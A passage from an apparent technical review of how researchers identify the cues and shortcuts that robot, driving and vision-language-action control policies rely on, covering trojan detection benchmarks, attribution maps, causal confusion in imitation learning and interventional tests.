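*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) came closer to testing synthesised pictures in this way. It used Casper and colleagues' 12 trojans and added four whose triggers the organisers kept secret, so competitors had to propose a trigger themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one entry that first optimises an image to produce the wrong answer, then describes that image in words, and finally uses a diffusion model to make a clearer picture from both. This makes the trigger easier to recognise, but a mistake in the description could carry over into the final picture.

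Trojan detection has also extended to policies. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists reinforcement-learning agents among the 18 types of model in the TrojAI programme, which ran detection and repair tasks from 2020 to 2024. Detecting a trojan in an agent is useful for security, but designers who want to know which cue a controller uses also need to identify the trigger.

A trojan is only a partial model of a natural shortcut. Casper and colleagues placed each patch or style trigger in about one training image in 3,000, and the trigger led to a wrong answer, whereas a controller's shortcut may be present in nearly every training scene and lead to the right action. Attribution maps are more likely to expose such a cue because ordinary frames contain it, as they did in Amidar. But the cue may be harder to recognise as a shortcut because it looks like a normal part of the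 scene. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than real faults.

These detection rates also limit how much reassurance a clean picture can give. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a controller relies on some shortcut, and uses a method that detects a quarter of such shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. A quarter is the rate at which caricatures detected networks trained with a number that revealed the class. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut is

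(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) ≈ 0.24

so it falls only from 30 to 24 per cent. With a method that detected 90 per cent of shortcuts, it would fall to about 4 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for activation maximisation on controllers, and it would probably vary with the kind of shortcut.

A blind test could measure how well people can identify shortcuts from preferred inputs. One team would train some controllers with various shortcuts and others with none, then confirm by intervention which cues each one uses. A second team would receive only the controllers and their preferred inputs, and would have to name any shortcuts without a list of options. The controllers without planted shortcuts would show how often the second team raises false alarms. If that team named a cue that the first had not planted, changing the cue would show whether it was a false alarm or a shortcut that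 both teams had missed.

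## Evidence from driving networks and physical robots

Most of the controllers in this section learned by imitation, including the driving networks, the drones and the large robot policies that follow written instructions. These networks received recorded observations and learned, without any reward, to reproduce the action that a person or another controller took in each one. The original policies of the walking robots and of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, were trained with reinforcement learning.

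None of the studies below used activation maximisation, although one could apply it to any of these networks. Robotics researchers have mostly used other evidence, apart from work in simulation such as Dai and colleagues' on robot arms and Rupprecht and colleagues' on driving. They have drawn attribution maps, fitted simpler models to a policy's behaviour, and changed the scene, the training data or the network's internal activity.

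### Real-valued steering

PilotNet, a driving network from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. An output of zero means straight ahead. PilotNet learned from human driving (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*). Its training data also included images that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, each with a steering command that would bring it back.

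To find the parts of an image that matter, they averaged the responses of all the filters in each of the five convolutional layers. They then worked down from the top layer:

M₅ = Ā₅

M_l = Ā_l × up(M_{l+1})

where Ā_l is the averaged map of layer l, and "up" enlarges a map to the size of the layer below. The final map highlighted lane markings and the bases of cars. On a road without markings, it highlighted the parked cars or the grass along the edge.

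This calculation leaves out the steering output and the three fully connected layers that compute it. Randomising the weights in those layers would make the car steer erratically but leave the map unchanged. So the map shows where the convolutional layers respond strongly, which may not be the parts of the image that affect the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the highlighted regions directly. They widened the regions by 30 pixels and slid them sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place, then slid only the rest, and then the whole image. Across 200 images, sliding the highlighted regions changed the median steering command almost as much as sliding the whole image, while sliding the rest had a much smaller effect.

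This test is much better evidence than the map, because it measures a real-valued action and a lane that moves sideways resembles what the camera sees when the car drifts. But it shifts whole regions, and one region may contain a lane marking, a kerb and a shadow that all move together. The regions may also be very large. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy, 2020), which reused the network, gives its input size as 200 by 66 pixels. If the 30 pixels refer to that image, a single highlighted pixel can grow into a patch of 61 by 61, or 28 per cent of the picture. Sliding random regions of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from size alone. Repainting only the lane markings slightly to one side would test whether PilotNet uses them.

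Samak and colleagues trained three small networks of their own to steer a simulated car on a race track, on a winding mountain road and around traffic cones. Before any other test, they displayed each convolutional layer's response to an image from the training data. These activation maps lit up at road boundaries, lane markings or cones, and from this alone they concluded that the networks had learned to detect these features. As with PilotNet's map, this does not show whether the responses affect the steering. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a report on another simulated car, interprets such maps in the same way.

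In later driving tests, the third car, which had trained among 20 cones, still drove without help when the researchers moved the cones and reduced their number to ten or none. This suggests that it responds to the cones themselves. The mountain-road car was less robust and drove without help only while the direction of the light stayed within 2 degrees of the original on one side and 4 degrees on the other. Its map had mainly shown solid lane markings. The network may also have relied on shadows, or the new light may have made the markings harder to detect, but the map gave no sign of either problem.

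### Compact drivers and drones

A smaller network might be easier to check. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) combined convolutional layers with a very small recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. According to a summary by Grosu, a co-author, the convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 features, and 19 neurons with 253 connections turn these into a steering command.

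In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani reports that the network focuses on the kerbside and the horizon, and that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. But the 19 neurons receive features that the convolutional layers have already extracted, so identifying each neuron's role does not establish what in the image produces those features. A network that followed a shadow along the kerb could show much the same focus. Activation maximisation could be practical here, because it would need only 32 preferred inputs, one for each feature.

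Lechner and colleagues also added noise to the camera images and found that their network was more robust to it than much larger ones. But noise degrades every cue, so this result doesn't identify which cue the network uses.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) tested several kinds of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, on the lane-keeping task. In all of them, the neurons' activity roughly matched the car's changing course, so this kind of interpretability is not unique to one design. This match is weak evidence of which cues a network uses, because the activity of a neuron that helps to steer will follow the bends whether the network detects them from lane markings or from trees.

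In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained related networks to fly drones to a red cube and compared saliency maps across several networks. They report that their continuous-time networks learned the causal structure of the task and navigated robustly where advanced recurrent networks failed. As with the red ball in the robot-arm study, a map centred on the cube can't show whether the network responds to the cube specifically or to anything red.

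Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained drones on human demonstrations to fly to a target, then tested whether they could find it in drastically different scenery. Of the networks compared, only liquid networks, whose neurons respond at speeds that depend on the input, transferred to the new places. An outside researcher quoted by Robohub called the performance remarkable but said the wider conclusions would need confirmation in other experiments.

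A drone that finds its target in a new place can't be relying on the trees in the old one. This test therefore rules out shortcuts that depend on the original surroundings, including some that nobody had listed. It doesn't show whether the drone recognises the target by its shape or only by its colour. Testing the drone with a second object of the same colour but a different shape would help to settle that.

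### Sensors on walking robots

Walking robots often act on measurements instead of images, which makes the possible cues easy to list. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu et al., 2023) used attribution to rank the signals that a simulated four-legged robot received. The most important ones included joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's velocity and rotation. New policies trained with only those signals performed about as well as policies with more.

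Successful retraining on only the selected signals shows that they are sufficient for the task, but not that the original policy relied on them, because retraining creates a different policy. Suppose two sensors always agree, so x₁ = x₂, and the original policy is a = x₂. If attribution wrongly ranks x₁ first, retraining with x₁ alone produces a = x₁. The robot walks exactly as before, so the ranking seems correct. Legged robots have many overlapping signals. For example, the joint angles and the body's tilt determine a foot's height relative to the body.

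To test whether the original policy uses a signal, an experimenter would keep the policy's weights fixed, replace that signal with a reading from another moment of the walk, and measure the change in the joint commands. Retraining with only the lowest-ranked signals would test the ranking. If the robot still walked well, its success with the top-ranked signals would be weak support for the ranking.

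Copying a policy into a simpler model creates a similar difficulty. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot in four gaits and fitted tree-based models to its joint commands. These models reproduced 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the commands. Their importance scores mostly ranked the robot's own previous commands first.

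The original network may not have depended so heavily on previous commands. It issued 50 commands a second, so successive commands were probably similar, and each would predict the next even if the network calculated them from joint angles. One of the copies also earned over 10 per cent more reward than the original when walking. Close agreement between commands therefore doesn't guarantee that two policies behave the same, let alone use the same signals.

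Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, examined which measurements matter at each stage of a stride. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional simulated runner with 17 measurements and six joint torques. They recorded 5,000 states from one trained policy and grouped them into ten phases, choosing the number of phases that made the next phase most predictable. For each phase they fitted a model of the form

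a = Σ_i f_i(s_i) + b

where a is one torque, s_i is one measurement, f_i is a curve learned from the data and b is a constant.

In one airborne phase, the torso's height, its vertical speed and the thigh angles had the most influence on the torques. Another phase led about equally often to a new stride or to an extra landing and jump. The body's pitching speed had more influence when the extra jump followed. Yasui and colleagues infer that the policy uses this speed to switch between the two outcomes.

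The fitted models explained between 61 and 90 per cent of the variation in the torques. Yasui and colleagues argue that they don't need exact torques if the models capture which measurements the policy depends on, but they never changed a measurement to check whether the models do.

The inference about switching has another weakness. Each measurement's score was the average size of its contribution. If f_i is a straight line with slope w, this average grows with the spread of s_i as well as with w. Pitching speed could therefore score higher before the extra jump because it varied more there, even if the policy responded to it in the same way. A faster-pitching body may also need an extra landing for physical reasons. Giving the policy a false reading of the pitching speed, without changing the simulated body, would separate the policy's response from the physics.

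### Causal confusion

An imitating network can perform worse when it receives more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and drives well. In causal confusion, the imitator acts on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, in this case a light that braking turns on.

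"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the problem in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. A network trained with the number visible predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

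de Haan and colleagues also cite results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game. One of them also received the car's past positions.

| Network | Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

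The network with more information predicted human driving better but drove little more than half as far as the other network. Accurate predictions on recorded driving therefore don't rule out causal confusion. Reinforcement learning protects against it to some extent, because a policy that waited for the brake light would collide during training and lose reward. But reinforcement learning doesn't protect against cues that remain reliable while the policy acts, such as the fixed position of the coin in CoinRun.

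The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to search for the right cues by experiment. They train a single network

a = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is a list of n features of the observation and G is a list of n ones and zeros. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero hides a feature. Because G varies at random during training, the network learns 2ⁿ policies, one for each set of visible features. The researchers then run policies with different settings of G to see which earn the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. The designers can be certain that the chosen policy doesn't use the hidden features. With camera images, though, they first need a way to divide the image into meaningful features.

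Activation maximisation might well expose the dashboard light, since the preferred input for braking could contain a lit lamp. Other shortcuts would be harder to expose. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concerns networks that infer their own previous action from a history of observations and repeat it. This shortcut depends on the change between frames, which a single still image can't show.

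*GABRIL* (2025), a recent remedy, uses records of where people look to guide training. If this makes the network respond more strongly in those places, a map of its responses becomes weaker evidence, because training has directly encouraged those responses. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that the problem remains unsolved. Apart from repeatedly asking an expert, which is general but labour-intensive, each known case has needed its own remedy, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another.

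### Shortcuts in large robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They build on networks already trained on images and text. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite this training, three such policies consistently picked up a drink can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

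They trace the problem to the training data. The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate sources. Each source tends to have its own tasks, backgrounds and camera positions, so the background can reveal the task. To measure this, they consider two equally large sources that share no tasks and no viewpoints. If u is the task-relevant factor and v the irrelevant one, the normalised mutual information between them is

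Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of u and v within each source, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per source, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per source, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which four tasks are possible. More variety makes the shortcut less useful for choosing an action, but doesn't remove it.

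In a test on a physical arm, Xing and colleagues trained the policy π₀ to handle one object seen from one camera position and another object from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, and its shortcut score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object seen from both positions, success rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut score fell to 0. They acknowledge that they did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection, and call for interpretability methods that could do so.

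Smaller policies have the same problem. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if the book was free and upwards if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls usually occurred in front of a white background. The trained policy often pulled sideways when the background was white, even when this made the upper book fall, and succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

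Agia and colleagues estimated how each demonstration had affected the policy's success, without inspecting the policy's image features. They used gradients to calculate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of each action in the trial runs. They added these changes for successful runs and subtracted them for failed ones. Training on the demonstrations this method favoured raised success to 84 per cent.

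The method correctly identified sideways pulls in front of a white background as harmful. A rival method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but did not cause them. However, the background stayed white in every test, and the improvement came from a retrained policy. Running the original policy with the other background would have tested its reliance on the colour more directly.

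### Crossing the cue and the instruction

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates shortcut-following from other failures. During training, each instruction always appears with its own visual cue. In the test, they pair each instruction with the other cue and count how often the robot carries out the instruction and how often it attempts the task that went with the cue in training.

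A physical robot was instructed to place a cup on the left or right. Purple cups had always gone left and green cups right. In a second version of the experiment, a blue towel also appeared in the background with the purple cup. The table shows the results in per cent for two versions of the SmolVLA policy, each built on a different pretrained network.

| Cue in training | Policy | Success with familiar pairs | Success with crossed pairs | Followed the cue |
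|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last policy scored perfectly in familiar scenes but followed the cue instead of the instruction in every crossed trial. Each row describes only one trained network, so another training run might give different figures. Comparing the two policies shows that the training data alone don't determine whether a policy learns a shortcut.

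A policy can have a low success rate without following the cue. In a simulated task where the camera angle revealed the instruction, π₀ never succeeded with crossed pairs and followed the angle in 99 per cent of trials. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10 per cent, but never followed the angle. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with swapped viewpoints. The paper's training method raised the policy's success rate from 0 to 0.58 and lowered its shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05.

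Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They defined an action margin,

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where h is the internal activity that leads to the action in a crossed scene. The other two terms are the average activity in familiar scenes with the same instruction (c_task) and with the same cue (c_cue). A positive value means that the activity is closer to that for the cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, the margin closely tracked the rate of shortcut-following, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

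To find out where the cue enters the network, they blocked the action-producing part from reading the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. Using this technique, called attention knockout, they found that the image pushes the activity towards the cue in early layers. In some policies, later layers use the instruction to correct this push. Unlike a preferred input, the action margin and attention knockout require the experimenter to know the suspected cue in advance.

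An internal measurement can wrongly suggest that a policy follows the instruction. In one experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image during training. By their measure, the instruction then accounted for over 90 per cent of the combined influence of instruction and cue on the internal activity. Yet π₀ still followed the cue in 68 per cent of crossed trials. A different training method, which made the visual signal for the task unstable, eliminated the shortcut in π₀. A simple classifier could still read the task from the image features, so the network had kept this information even though it did not control the action.

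### Steering neurons in large policies

Researchers can also change a large policy's behaviour by controlling individual neurons. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* labels the neurons without activation maximisation. If v is the direction in which a neuron pushes the network's internal activity, the method calculates

p = softmax(Wv)

where W is the matrix that the network uses to turn internal activity into words. The 20 most probable words give the neuron a meaning, such as "up" or "forward". The team compared these meanings with words for movement, removed neurons with mixed meanings by hand and kept ten.

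Setting such neurons to a strong fixed value could reduce task success to 1.8 per cent, compared with about 71 per cent without steering. A controller that adjusted the neurons during the movement achieved 74 per cent success when steering the arm's height and 76 per cent when steering its speed. The neurons can therefore influence the movement without preventing the arm from completing the task.

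The word labels describe a neuron's effect on the output, not what activates it. A neuron labelled "up" might respond to the target object, to the instruction or to a background that accompanied upward movements in training. Activation maximisation could suggest which of these the neuron responds to, and an experimenter could then test this by pairing each background with each instruction. The study did not investigate what activates the neurons, because its aim was to control the robot's movement.
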